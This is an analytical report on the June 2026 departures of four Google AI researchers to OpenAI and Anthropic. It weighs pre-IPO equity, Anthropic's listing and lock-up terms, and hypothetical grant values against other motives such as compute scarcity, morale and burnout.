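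Google could in theory pay its researchers a bonus tied to Anthropic's share price. This would give them some of the financial benefit of moving there, but it would also reward them when a competitor did well.

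## What equity did Anthropic and OpenAI offer, and when could staff sell it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both offered staff equity in a company built around AI models, but Anthropic's became easier to sell much sooner. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, five months after Jumper announced his move, and let staff sell a small part of their holdings from the first day. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, so its staff still depend on company-arranged sales. Someone who joined either company in June 2026 could probably sell little or nothing that year because few, if any, of their shares would have vested.

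### OpenAI's switch from profit units to stock

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. It paid staff in profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the arm's future profits rather than shares. Their price followed the company's valuation, and staff could sell them when OpenAI arranged a sale, so in practice they worked much like stock. But they were poorly suited to a stock exchange listing, because buyers there expect ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

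On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the limit and replaced the old arrangement with ordinary stock in a new company, OpenAI Group. By the time Shazeer agreed to join, a recruit could expect stock, or rights to stock, that an IPO would make easy to sell.

OpenAI also let new staff earn their equity sooner. Technology companies commonly hold back all of a recruit's equity for the first year, a rule called a cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025, and that December the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was dropping it. Without a cliff, someone who leaves after three months keeps a little equity. That makes it less risky to give up unvested Google stock to join, although a researcher of Shazeer's standing could probably negotiate his own terms.

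### Selling shares before an IPO

Both companies had held tender offers, and OpenAI's were larger. In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of equity at a $500 billion valuation. According to the Chinese technology site 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest sold an average of about $8.3 million each.

OpenAI let people sell only equity they had held for at least two years. For an October 2025 sale, the cut-off was October 2023, so recent hires could not sell. Someone who received equity in early 2023 could have qualified, contrary to 36氪's conclusion that the rule excluded everyone hired after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

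By August 2026, OpenAI had completed another staff share sale, of about $7 billion, at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. OpenAI bought these shares from current and former staff itself, whereas it had previously brought in outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The three sales, including one of $1.5 billion in 2024, totaled more than $15 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*.

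A researcher who joined OpenAI that summer probably could not sell equity in the August sale. If OpenAI kept the two-year rule, equity granted in June 2026 would not qualify for a tender offer until June 2028. An IPO would be the researcher's best chance of selling sooner.

Anthropic held its sale in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 4 February that the company was arranging for some employees to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, excluding the more than $20 billion it expected to raise in a funding round then under way. Investors were reportedly ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of staff shares, but 金融界, relaying The Information, writes that the final sale was smaller. This may be because some staff expected a better price after an IPO.

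By late May, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before new investment, more than two and a half times the February figure, so staff who had kept their shares were much richer on paper. Staff may have turned down cash because they expected further gains, but tax or the limits on who could sell may also have kept the total sold down.

It is unclear exactly how much Anthropic's staff sold. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity* that Anthropic and OpenAI staff had cashed out a combined $14 billion by mid-June. If that total includes OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 sales, Anthropic's staff would account for about $5.9 billion, which doesn't fit well with a sale that fell short of $5 billion to $6 billion. The two accounts may cover different sales.

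### How Anthropic's new grants were priced

Anthropic had both options and RSUs outstanding when it listed. A recruit in June 2026 probably received RSUs, since the share price had climbed too far for options to be attractive. This is an inference, and Anthropic had often used options to recruit (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*).

As at Alphabet, the share price at the time of a grant usually determines how many RSUs a given sum buys. For options, US tax rules encourage companies to set the fixed price no lower than the current fair value of an ordinary share, which a private company gets from an outside appraiser. Either way, someone who joins late can't get equity at the price early staff got.

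The funding round of 28 May is the best public guide to Anthropic's share price in June. Investors in part of that round paid $589.01 a share, according to Forge, a marketplace for private company shares. At that price, the $965 billion valuation implies about 1.64 billion fully diluted shares. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after its IPO, which added only about 1.1 billion, so the company appears to have split each share into ten after the May round. Adjusted for that split, the May price was about $58.90.

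The appraised value of an ordinary share may have been lower. If Anthropic were sold at a low price, the May investors had the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders received anything, and appraisers usually discount ordinary shares for that reason. If the discount was 20%, an ordinary share would have been appraised at $47.12, and a $1 million offer would have been 21,222 RSUs at that price, compared with 16,978 at the investors' price. Investors' shares normally convert into ordinary shares at an IPO, after which every share is worth the same, so using the appraised price could have made a recruit's grant worth 25% more.

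Staff other than the founders also get Class E stock, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so it adds nothing to their pay.

### Why the $2.91 options do not describe a June recruit

Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average fixed price of $2.91, alongside more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the IPO price of $83, the average option was worth about $80 before tax. A researcher hired in June 2026 almost certainly didn't get options on those terms.

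The options' fixed prices averaged $2.91. If 10% of the options had a fixed price of $29.10, the other 90% would have to be free to produce that average, so fewer than 10% can have had a fixed price of even half the May share price. Nearly all the options must therefore date from when Anthropic was worth far less, and most of them presumably belong to people who had joined by then.

If a recruit received options in June to buy shares at $47.12, each one would have been worth $35.88 at the IPO price, less than half as much as the average option.

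### The reported staff windfall

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined IPO windfall of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reaches a matching estimate from the final prospectus by multiplying all the shares under options and RSUs by $83.

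| Award | Shares (billions) | Value at $83 | Cost to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.774 | $147.3 billion | $5.2 billion |
| RSUs | 1.027 | $85.2 billion | None |
| Total | 2.801 | $232.5 billion | $5.2 billion |

The RSUs in the table, worth $85.2 billion of the total, had not yet been earned, so staff would receive them only if they stayed in their jobs. Some of the options may have been unvested too. Staff could therefore have owned at most about $142 billion outright from these awards on the day of the IPO, after paying to exercise their options but before tax. The table counts only unearned RSUs, which probably also explains why its count is slightly below Newsweek's 1.1 billion, which came from an earlier filing.

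Dividing the total by 5,300 employees gives $43.9 million each, but this average is a poor guide to a typical employee's holdings because early staff hold far more than recent recruits, and former employees may own some of the options. Newsweek also cites model-based estimates by Hill.com that nearly every worker became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 had holdings of more than $10 million and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. These estimates are more useful than the average because they allow for differences between staff, but Anthropic has not published individual holdings that would confirm them.

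Anthropic's accounts suggest a much smaller figure for stock pay. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but an operating profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted measure, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Companies normally leave stock pay out of adjusted profit, so it probably made up much of the $2.3 billion difference. Alphabet's stock pay cost $15.2 billion over the same six months.

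This comparison may understate what Anthropic was giving its staff. If its RSUs paid out only after an IPO, US accounting rules required the company to wait until the IPO to record their cost.

### Anthropic's listing and what the company was worth

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October. In an amendment on 10 November, it proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It then increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83, above the range. The offering raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Under the S-1, some existing shareholders could also sell in the offering, so Anthropic may not have received all of the money.

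The shares opened on the Nasdaq exchange at $111.50 on 19 November, reached at least $115.10 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. They fell another 9% the next day to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

Reports of Anthropic's market value that week ranged from $1.27 trillion to more than $2 trillion, mostly because they counted different numbers of shares and partly because the share price changed.

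| Share price | 13.1 billion shares | 13.4 billion shares | 18.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (IPO price) | $1.09 trillion | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| $111.50 (opening price) | $1.46 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.27 trillion | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $88.30 (second close) | $1.16 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $1.60 trillion |

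Newsweek's valuation of $1.27 trillion at the first close implies 13.1 billion shares. That count also fits EconoTimes's $1.02 trillion valuation at the top of the earlier price range, so it probably dates from before Anthropic enlarged the offering. MarketWatch uses 13.4 billion, the number of shares outstanding after the IPO and a private sale of stock alongside it. That total includes 147 million extra shares that the banks running the IPO had the right to buy.

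*Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) links to a $1.5 trillion valuation. Dividing that by the $83 offer price gives the largest share count, 18.1 billion. This count must be fully diluted, and it is 4.7 billion higher than MarketWatch's. Options and RSUs account for 2.8 billion of the difference, and convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, probably account for much of the rest.

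Newsweek's account of the first day mixes two of these counts. Newsweek reported that the company's value fell from over $2 trillion to $1.27 trillion by the close, a drop of more than a third. But the share price fell only about 16% from $115.10, so the higher value must be fully diluted and the lower one not.

Anthropic's fully diluted valuation, which is the right figure to compare with the $965 billion from May, had risen by about 55% when it priced the IPO. Because of dilution, the share price had risen by only 41%, from about $58.90 to $83. A June recruit would benefit only from the rise in the share price.

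### When Anthropic's staff can sell

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering a longer lock-up than usual. The final terms let staff start selling early but take about a year to free all the locked shares. The lock-up runs from 18 November, the date of the final prospectus.

| Earliest sale date | Shares released, at most | Holders |
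|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | Holders of Class A and Class N stock |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Same |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | Same |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | Same |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | Locked-up holders |

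After that, more shares unlock roughly every two weeks following each earnings report until all can be sold. Anthropic's business partners hold most of the Class N stock, so staff own only part of what becomes available from December.

The first release was aimed at staff. Dina describes it as letting them sell 10% of their shares on the opening day. The 10 November amendment set the limit at 10% of the whole group's locked securities and added other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The full 315 million shares would have been worth $30.6 billion at the first day's close. It isn't known how many staff sold, although 857 million Anthropic shares changed hands that day.

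Early sales of this kind often require a trading plan, but it is unclear whether Anthropic required one. Under such a plan, an employee decides in advance how many shares a broker will sell and when, which helps protect people who know unpublished company news from accusations of insider trading. US rules require a wait of at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale for ordinary employees, and at least 90 days for directors and officers. If Anthropic required plans for sales on 19 November, employees had to adopt them by about 20 October, almost a week before the public S-1 came out.

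Most of the locked shares will stay locked for some time. The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that could be issued through options, RSUs and convertible notes. The releases in the table total about 3.3 billion, roughly a fifth of that.

MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer argues that this supply could push the price down as holders sell. That is a risk for staff who have to wait, but investors already know the dates and can allow for them in what they pay now. Many holders may also keep their shares.

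For someone hired in June 2026, vesting mattered more than the lock-up's first release dates. On a yearly schedule, their first shares would vest in June 2027, when the lock-up might still cover some of them.

### OpenAI's later listing

Some press reports in June said OpenAI might list as soon as September, but by 28 October Parekh described its IPO as expected in 2027. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, Stan (2026) also reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that OpenAI planned to list in 2027. OpenAI had warned in June that a listing might be some way off, so the later date did not break any promise to recruits.

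Shazeer's OpenAI equity therefore still has no public market price. The August tender offer valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the same as the March funding round, so the most recent price OpenAI paid its staff showed no rise since before he announced his move. Altman told Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That may help OpenAI when it lists, but Anthropic's shares fell on their second day of trading, which suggests that strong demand for an IPO doesn't guarantee a rising price afterwards.

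## How much could a researcher hired in June 2026 gain over staying at Google?

A researcher who left Google for Anthropic in June 2026 could have made a large gain on paper within six months. Anthropic's share price roughly doubled between its May funding round and early December, so a hypothetical $10 million grant at the May price would have grown to about $20.6 million. The gain over staying at Google would be smaller, because the researcher would have given up unvested Alphabet shares and any new stock from Google. OpenAI's last known share price was no higher than it was before Shazeer announced his move.

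### How to compare moving with staying

The later value of a stock grant is:

*value = dollar size when granted × fraction vested × (sale price ÷ price when granted)*

Suppose a company grants a researcher $1 million of RSUs at $100 a share. When half of them have vested and the share price is $150, the vested half is worth $1 million × 0.5 × 1.5, or $750,000. The growth multiple is the current share price divided by the price at grant, which is 1.5 here.

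A researcher who stays at Google keeps their unvested Alphabet shares and receives new grants. One who moves loses both and receives the new employer's grant, so:

*gain from moving = new employer's grant − new Google grants − forgone equity*

All three terms, including the forgone equity, use later values. A researcher who gives up $3 million of unvested Alphabet stock loses $4.5 million if the price then rises by 50%. Subtracting only the original $3 million would overstate the gain from moving.

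The figures below are before tax, which reduces the value of both companies' RSUs in a similar way. They also assume equal salaries and cash bonuses.

### A hypothetical $10 million grant

Suppose Google and a rival each offer a researcher $10 million of RSUs that vest over four years, and the researcher would give up $3 million of older Google stock by leaving. The researcher sells all the shares at the end of the fourth year. These amounts are invented, and the four researchers' real grants may have been much larger or smaller.

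If the rival's shares double and Alphabet's rise by 20%, the rival's grant is worth $20 million. Staying would have brought $15.6 million ($13 million × 1.2), so the researcher gains $4.4 million by moving. The table gives the result for other share prices.

| New employer's shares | Alphabet unchanged | Alphabet up 20% | Alphabet up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | −$8.0 million | −$10.6 million | −$14.5 million |
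| Stay level | −$3.0 million | −$5.6 million | −$9.5 million |
| Double | +$7.0 million | +$4.4 million | +$0.5 million |
| Quadruple | +$27.0 million | +$24.4 million | +$20.5 million |

The researcher breaks even when both choices are worth the same. If *n* is the new employer's growth multiple and *a* is Alphabet's, that happens when $10 million × *n* equals $13 million × *a*, or when *n* = 1.3*a*. For grants of any size, the break-even multiple is:

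*n = a × (new Google grants + forgone equity) ÷ new employer's grant*

In the example, the new employer's shares have to rise by 30% if Alphabet's stay level, by 56% if Alphabet's rise by 20%, and by 95% if Alphabet's rise by 50%. If Alphabet repeated its 87% rise from the start of 2025 to June 2026, the new employer's shares would have to rise by 143%.

The break-even multiple is higher for someone who leaves the new job early, because older Google stock would have vested sooner than the new grant does. Suppose $1.5 million of the forgone equity would have vested in the first year, $1 million in the second and $0.5 million in the third. After one year the researcher owns $2.5 million of the new grant, measured at its original price, and has given up $4 million of Google stock, so the break-even multiple is 1.6*a*. It falls to 1.5*a* after two years, 1.4*a* after three and 1.3*a* after four.

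### The effect of a larger grant

A rival that wants a well-known researcher will probably offer more than Google does. A $13 million grant would replace everything the researcher gives up by leaving, and a $20 million grant would far exceed it. The table compares the two grants, assuming Alphabet's shares rise by 20%.

| New employer's shares | $10 million grant | $13 million grant | $20 million grant |
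|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | −$10.6 million | −$9.1 million | −$5.6 million |
| Stay level | −$5.6 million | −$2.6 million | +$4.4 million |
| Double | +$4.4 million | +$10.4 million | +$24.4 million |
| Quadruple | +$24.4 million | +$36.4 million | +$64.4 million |
| Break-even multiple | 1.56 | 1.20 | 0.78 |

A researcher with a $13 million grant gains only if the new employer's shares grow faster than Alphabet's, while one with a $20 million grant comes out ahead even if the new employer's shares fall by a fifth. Doubling the grant has the same effect as doubling the share price. The researcher ends up $4.4 million ahead with a $20 million grant if the share price stays flat, or with a $10 million grant if it doubles.

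This matters for Business Insider's argument, which is about growth. If the new employer's shares double, the researcher with the $20 million grant gains $24.4 million over staying at Google, of which $10.4 million comes from faster growth on the first $13 million. The other $14 million is the extra $7 million in the offer, doubled. Google could have offset the extra $7 million by offering more Alphabet stock, but it couldn't have made Alphabet's shares grow as fast as Anthropic's.

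A researcher might therefore move for a very large offer without expecting much from the IPO. News that a rival had offered one of the four an enormous package would show that money was available, but not, by itself, that the researcher left because of the prospect of an IPO.

### What happened to Anthropic's share price

The starting price is about $58.90, which is what the May investors paid per share, adjusted for the apparent ten-for-one split. After a weak second day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell below the $83 offer price, touching $73.85 in the week of 23 November. They recovered to $106.45 on 30 November, their first close above $100, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) reports a close of $121.04 on 3 December. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points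 as Tech Stocks Sink* reports a further 4.1% rise on 4 December, which implies a price of about $126.

The table applies these prices to the hypothetical $10 million grant, as if it had fully vested. The last column gives the Alphabet share price at which staying would have been worth as much as the grant. It again assumes $13 million of Google stock, valued at the 4 June share price of $355.20.

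| Date | Anthropic share price | Multiple of May price | Value of grant | Break-even Alphabet price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer) | $83.00 | 1.41 | $14.1 million | $385 |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | 1.65 | $16.5 million | $451 |
| Week of 23 November (low) | $73.85 | 1.25 | $12.5 million | $343 |
| 30 November (close) | $106.45 | 1.81 | $18.1 million | $494 |
| 3 December (close) | $121.04 | 2.06 | $20.6 million | $561 |
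| 4 December (calculated) | About $126 | 2.14 | $21.4 million | $585 |

Alphabet traded at $349.39 in mid-September, about 2% below its early June price. If it had stayed at that price, the researcher would have been slightly behind at Anthropic's November low and about $7.8 million ahead on 3 December. Alphabet's shares may well have been higher by December, since they jumped about 7% on 30 November. Each rise equal to 10% of Alphabet's June price reduces the gain from moving by $1.3 million.

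Alphabet's share price would have had to rise 61% from mid-September, to $561, to erase the gain by 3 December. US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows during that period, as Stan notes. So someone with equal offers from the two companies had almost certainly gained on paper by moving to Anthropic.

The result also depends on how Anthropic priced the grant. If it used an appraised price 20% below what the May investors paid, the same $10 million would have bought more shares, worth $25.7 million on 3 December. If it waited until the end of Jumper's garden leave to price his grant, he could miss the whole rise from May to December.

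The December prices are only a guide to a June recruit's eventual gain, because none of the shares would have vested by then on a yearly schedule. The researchers also could not have known in June that the price would double, so the table is weak evidence of how large a gain they expected when they decided to move.

This calculation uses share prices because the company valuations are based on different share counts. The share price had risen 65% since the May valuation by the first day's close, but the $1.27 trillion valuation that Cameron gives for that close is only 32% higher than May's. Using that valuation would understate the hypothetical grant's value by $3.3 million.

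### The missing gain at OpenAI

The same calculation gives a loss so far for a researcher who chose OpenAI, as Shazeer did. OpenAI's August buyback valued the company at $852 billion, the same as in March, so its share price had probably changed little. If neither OpenAI's nor Alphabet's share price has changed, the hypothetical researcher is $3 million behind. Even a valuation of $1 trillion, the upper limit Reuters mentioned before the June filing, would have been a 17% rise, less than the 30% needed to break even.

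OpenAI's recent results make a quick rise in its valuation less likely. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target. Kiplinger says this was roughly unchanged from two months earlier. Investors in a 2027 listing may still value OpenAI at much more than $852 billion, but a researcher who joined in June is taking a bigger risk on the listing price than one who joined Anthropic.

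These results show that a planned IPO does not guarantee an advantage over Alphabet stock. Equity could still have been a motive for Shazeer. He may have expected a large gain, or OpenAI may have offered him a grant so large that he would benefit even if its share price stayed flat.

### Was a tenfold gain realistic?

When people describe pre-IPO equity as a route to extraordinary wealth, they usually suggest gains of many times the original grant. For a June recruit's Anthropic shares to rise tenfold, the company would have to be worth more than $9.65 trillion, ten times its May valuation, because it has issued new shares since May. The table uses the fully diluted count of 18.1 billion shares and assumes no further dilution.

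| Multiple of May share price | Share price | Company value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $29.45 | $0.53 trillion |
| 1 | $58.90 | $1.07 trillion |
| 2 | $117.80 | $2.13 trillion |
| 4 | $235.60 | $4.26 trillion |
| 10 | $589.00 | $10.66 trillion |

Anthropic's shares had doubled by 3 December. If they reached four times their starting price, the company would be worth about as much as Alphabet was in June, which is demanding but not absurd for a company growing this fast. A tenfold gain would require the price to rise almost fivefold from its 3 December level.

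Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly enough to make a tenfold gain conceivable. It was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The third-quarter rate amounts to about $67 billion a year, and Anthropic's value on 3 December was about 33 times that. If investors kept paying 33 times revenue, a tenfold gain would require revenue of roughly $330 billion a year.

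Anthropic would get there in a little over a year if it kept growing 45% a quarter, as it did in the third. But Mowshowitz regarded even that as a slowdown, and companies find it harder to grow at such rates as they get bigger. Investors are paying 33 times revenue largely because they expect more growth, so the ratio would probably fall as growth slowed. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, which would be hard to pay for if sales fell short of expectations.

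Some analysts thought the shares were already far too expensive. Cameron reports that Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Newsweek that Anthropic's valuation assumed it would win at everything. In October, the research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. At that value, each of the 18.1 billion shares would be worth about $8, and the $10 million grant would be worth $1.4 million. The estimate is best treated as an extreme case, because investors in early December valued Anthropic at about 15 times as much, but it shows how much a researcher could lose.

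In June, a researcher could therefore reasonably hope for a gain of two to four times, and even a doubling would be a lot of money on a very large grant. A tenfold gain was possible but unlikely.

### Early hires and late hires

People who joined Anthropic earlier had already received most of the gains from its growth. Forge lists the share price investors paid in each funding round, and the table below divides those prices by ten to adjust for the split. It assumes each employee received $1 million of stock at the investors' price, as options in 2023 and as RSUs in 2025 and 2026. The figures for options are the gains after paying the fixed price for the shares.

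| Date and type of grant | Price at grant | Worth at $83 (offer) | Worth at $121.04 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, options | $1.12 | $72.9 million | $106.8 million |
| October 2023, options | $3.00 | $26.7 million | $39.3 million |
| September 2025, RSUs | $14.10 | $5.9 million | $8.6 million |
| February 2026, RSUs | $25.91 | $3.2 million | $4.7 million |
| May 2026, RSUs | $58.90 | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |

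At the IPO price, the gain on the May 2023 options was about 50 times the total value of the May 2026 RSUs. Someone who joined in February 2026 would have ended up with more than twice as much as someone who joined in June with the same dollar grant.

The 2023 employee took a much larger risk. Investors valued Anthropic at $4.55 billion then, it had far less revenue, and the employee's options could easily have ended up worthless. The June recruits received equity in a safer company at a higher valuation.

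Dilution has also strongly affected staff since 2023. Between the May 2023 and May 2026 rounds, Anthropic's valuation rose 212-fold, but its share price rose only 52-fold because the number of shares roughly quadrupled. An estimate of a 2023 employee's gain based on the two valuations would therefore be about four times too large.

### Why a risky grant is worth less to the person who holds it

The calculations so far treat an expected dollar of Anthropic stock as equal to an expected dollar of Alphabet stock, but a researcher may not value them equally. Investment funds can hold hundreds of companies, so a fall in one does limited damage. An employee with most of their wealth in a single stock cannot spread the risk, and if the company runs into trouble, they may lose their job just as the stock falls.

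Anthropic's share price swung widely in its first weeks on the market. It fell 24% from the first day's close to its low the following week, and by 3 December it had risen 64% from that low. The next morning it reached $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47, less than 20 minutes after trading opened, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). It still finished the day higher than it had started.

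A lock-up makes this worse because it stops staff from selling during such swings, and usually also from buying financial protection against a fall. Moadel (2026) warns in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that insider sales and expiring lock-ups could determine whether the shares stay above $100. But Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares.

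Economists often model the dislike of risk by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth brings the same increase in satisfaction. Suppose the new employer's $10 million grant is equally likely to end up worth $5 million or $25 million, an average of $15 million. For simplicity, suppose staying at Google would bring a certain $13 million.

A researcher with $2 million in savings would end up with either $7 million or $27 million after moving. Under this assumption, they would value that gamble as much as a guaranteed total of √(7 × 27), or about $13.7 million. Subtracting their $2 million in savings makes the grant worth $11.7 million to them. That is less than the $13 million from Google, so they should stay, even though moving pays more on average.

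For a researcher who already has $500 million, the same grant is worth √(505 × 525) − 500, or about $14.9 million. That is almost its full average value, and more than Google's $13 million, so this researcher should move. The first researcher discounts the grant by about 22% for risk, and the second by less than 1%. To break even, the first researcher needs the grant to grow by an average multiple of about 1.66 and the second needs about 1.31, compared with 1.3 for someone who doesn't mind risk.

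Sought-after researchers can also limit their losses by changing jobs again. If the new employer's shares halved after a year, a researcher with the $10 million grant would have $1.25 million of vested stock and $3.75 million unvested. A new $10 million offer from Google or another lab would more than replace the unvested stock. Shazeer had already returned to Google once, on very good terms. An ordinary engineer could not count on such an offer, so a fall in the share price would be a more serious risk.

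A wealthier researcher can accept a risky grant more easily, but the extra money matters less to them. The researcher with $500 million gains the equivalent of $1.9 million by moving, less than 0.4% of their wealth. If Shazeer had hundreds of millions from the Character.AI deal, a grant of this size would have changed his finances very little. OpenAI would have had to offer him far more to make money alone a strong reason to leave.

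## What reasons other than equity did researchers have to leave Google?

Google's AI researchers complained of scarce computing power, slow decisions, exhausting hours and a shift from open-ended science to Gemini products. Some also objected to the company's military work. Reporters have documented these complaints fairly well across Google, but have connected few of them to the four researchers who left in June 2026.

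### What the four researchers said

Shazeer gave no reason for leaving. He wrote that the decision had been difficult, that he was proud of what he and his colleagues had built at Google, and that he looked forward to working with OpenAI's "exceptional team" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years". So OpenAI's interest in Shazeer long predates its IPO plans, but Altman didn't say whether he had made earlier offers or why this one succeeded.

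Jumper gave no reason for moving to Anthropic. In *AlphaFold team lead departs Google DeepMind after 9 years to join Anthropic*, he thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his PhD. He called Google DeepMind "a special place" and said he would still be excited to hear about its discoveries. He planned to take time to recharge before starting at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Adler and Pritzel appear to have said nothing publicly about their moves.

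Friendly farewell posts are weak evidence that researchers were happy at Google, because frustrated ones would probably write much the same thing. A researcher who leaves may want to recruit former colleagues or come back one day, as Shazeer had already done once. Jumper had a further reason to be polite if he was going to spend a year on Google's payroll.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned the same month and publicly blamed Google's deal with the Pentagon. Shazeer and Jumper made no such complaint. That is a slight reason to doubt that either left in protest, but it is little evidence of whether they had quieter frustrations.

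### Fortune's interviews with DeepMind staff

The most direct accounts come from three current and two former DeepMind staff, who spoke to Nolan for an article published on 27 August. They blamed the recent departures on falling morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race, as well as pre-IPO stock and cash-heavy offers from rivals. Staff also said the lab's purpose had changed. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

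*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published earlier that month, reported similar views from three current employees and one former employee. Some people may have spoken to Nolan for both articles, so the two together draw on between five and nine people.

The sources were all anonymous, which let them speak more freely, but readers can't tell whether any of them knew the four researchers well. Unhappy employees are probably also more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. And the current staff were explaining why other people had left.

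The staff interviewed named both equity and discontent, which is evidence against explaining the departures by either one alone. One employee described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Neither article ranks the causes, so the interviews don't support Business Insider's view that equity mattered more.

One engineer told Nolan that Google had given some staff big retention and equity bonuses, but employees said these had not been enough to offset burnout. Perhaps more money could not solve the problem, or perhaps the bonuses were smaller than what Google's rivals were offering, but the articles give no amounts.

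### Morale and Google's place in the AI race

Google's researchers had much less reason for frustration in late 2025, when the company's Gemini 3 model outperformed its rivals and OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency, in response. By June 2026, however, Google's top models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, Kahn wrote. Google was also taking about four months between leading models, and in that time Anthropic had released two significant updates and a new class of model.

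Three DeepMind engineers blamed delays to the next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, on Google's failure to prioritise coding. One of them told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and said its teams were focused on it.

Adler may have felt this frustration, since he worked on AI coding at Google and went to one of the two companies that had pulled ahead in it. Jumper had reportedly moved to AI coding work as well. If so, he may have left to get back to science, or because he liked the new work and wanted to do it at a company that was ahead.

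The low morale that staff described in interviews in August can explain at most part of why the four researchers left. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June and mid-July release dates and was still unreleased in early August, so some of the low morale must have developed after the four had decided to leave. Their departures probably contributed to it.

Burnout is a better reason to leave Google than to join OpenAI or Anthropic. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the lab was trying to catch up. Both rivals were in the same race, so a researcher could hardly expect a gentler pace there. Jumper's wish to recharge suggests he was tired, though a year of garden leave would have forced him to rest anyway.

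### Competition for computing power

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so their share of the company's chips largely determines how fast they can work. An experiment that takes 10 days on 1,000 chips would take a researcher with only 100 chips about 100 days, if the work divides evenly, and by then a rival might have tried the same idea.

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Its researchers compete for the chips with Google products, such as search, and with customers who rent them through Google Cloud. In the spring of 2026, Google had a backlog of more than $460 billion in cloud contracts, and chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that the company was "compute constrained in the near term".

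Much of what is known about the effect on researchers comes from Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). It appeared on 18 May, a month before Shazeer's announcement, so the complaint wasn't made up to explain the June departures. Hoodline (2026) credits the same findings to the Los Angeles Times, which appears to have run Bloomberg's article. The Star also published the full text as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

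The Bloomberg article quotes former Google researchers by name, unlike Fortune's interviews. Andrew Dai found that Gemini could not work out from photographs of a board game who was winning. He wanted to build AI that was better at interpreting images, but concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google, so he left to found a startup, Elorian. He also said that Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, which led some people to abandon their work.

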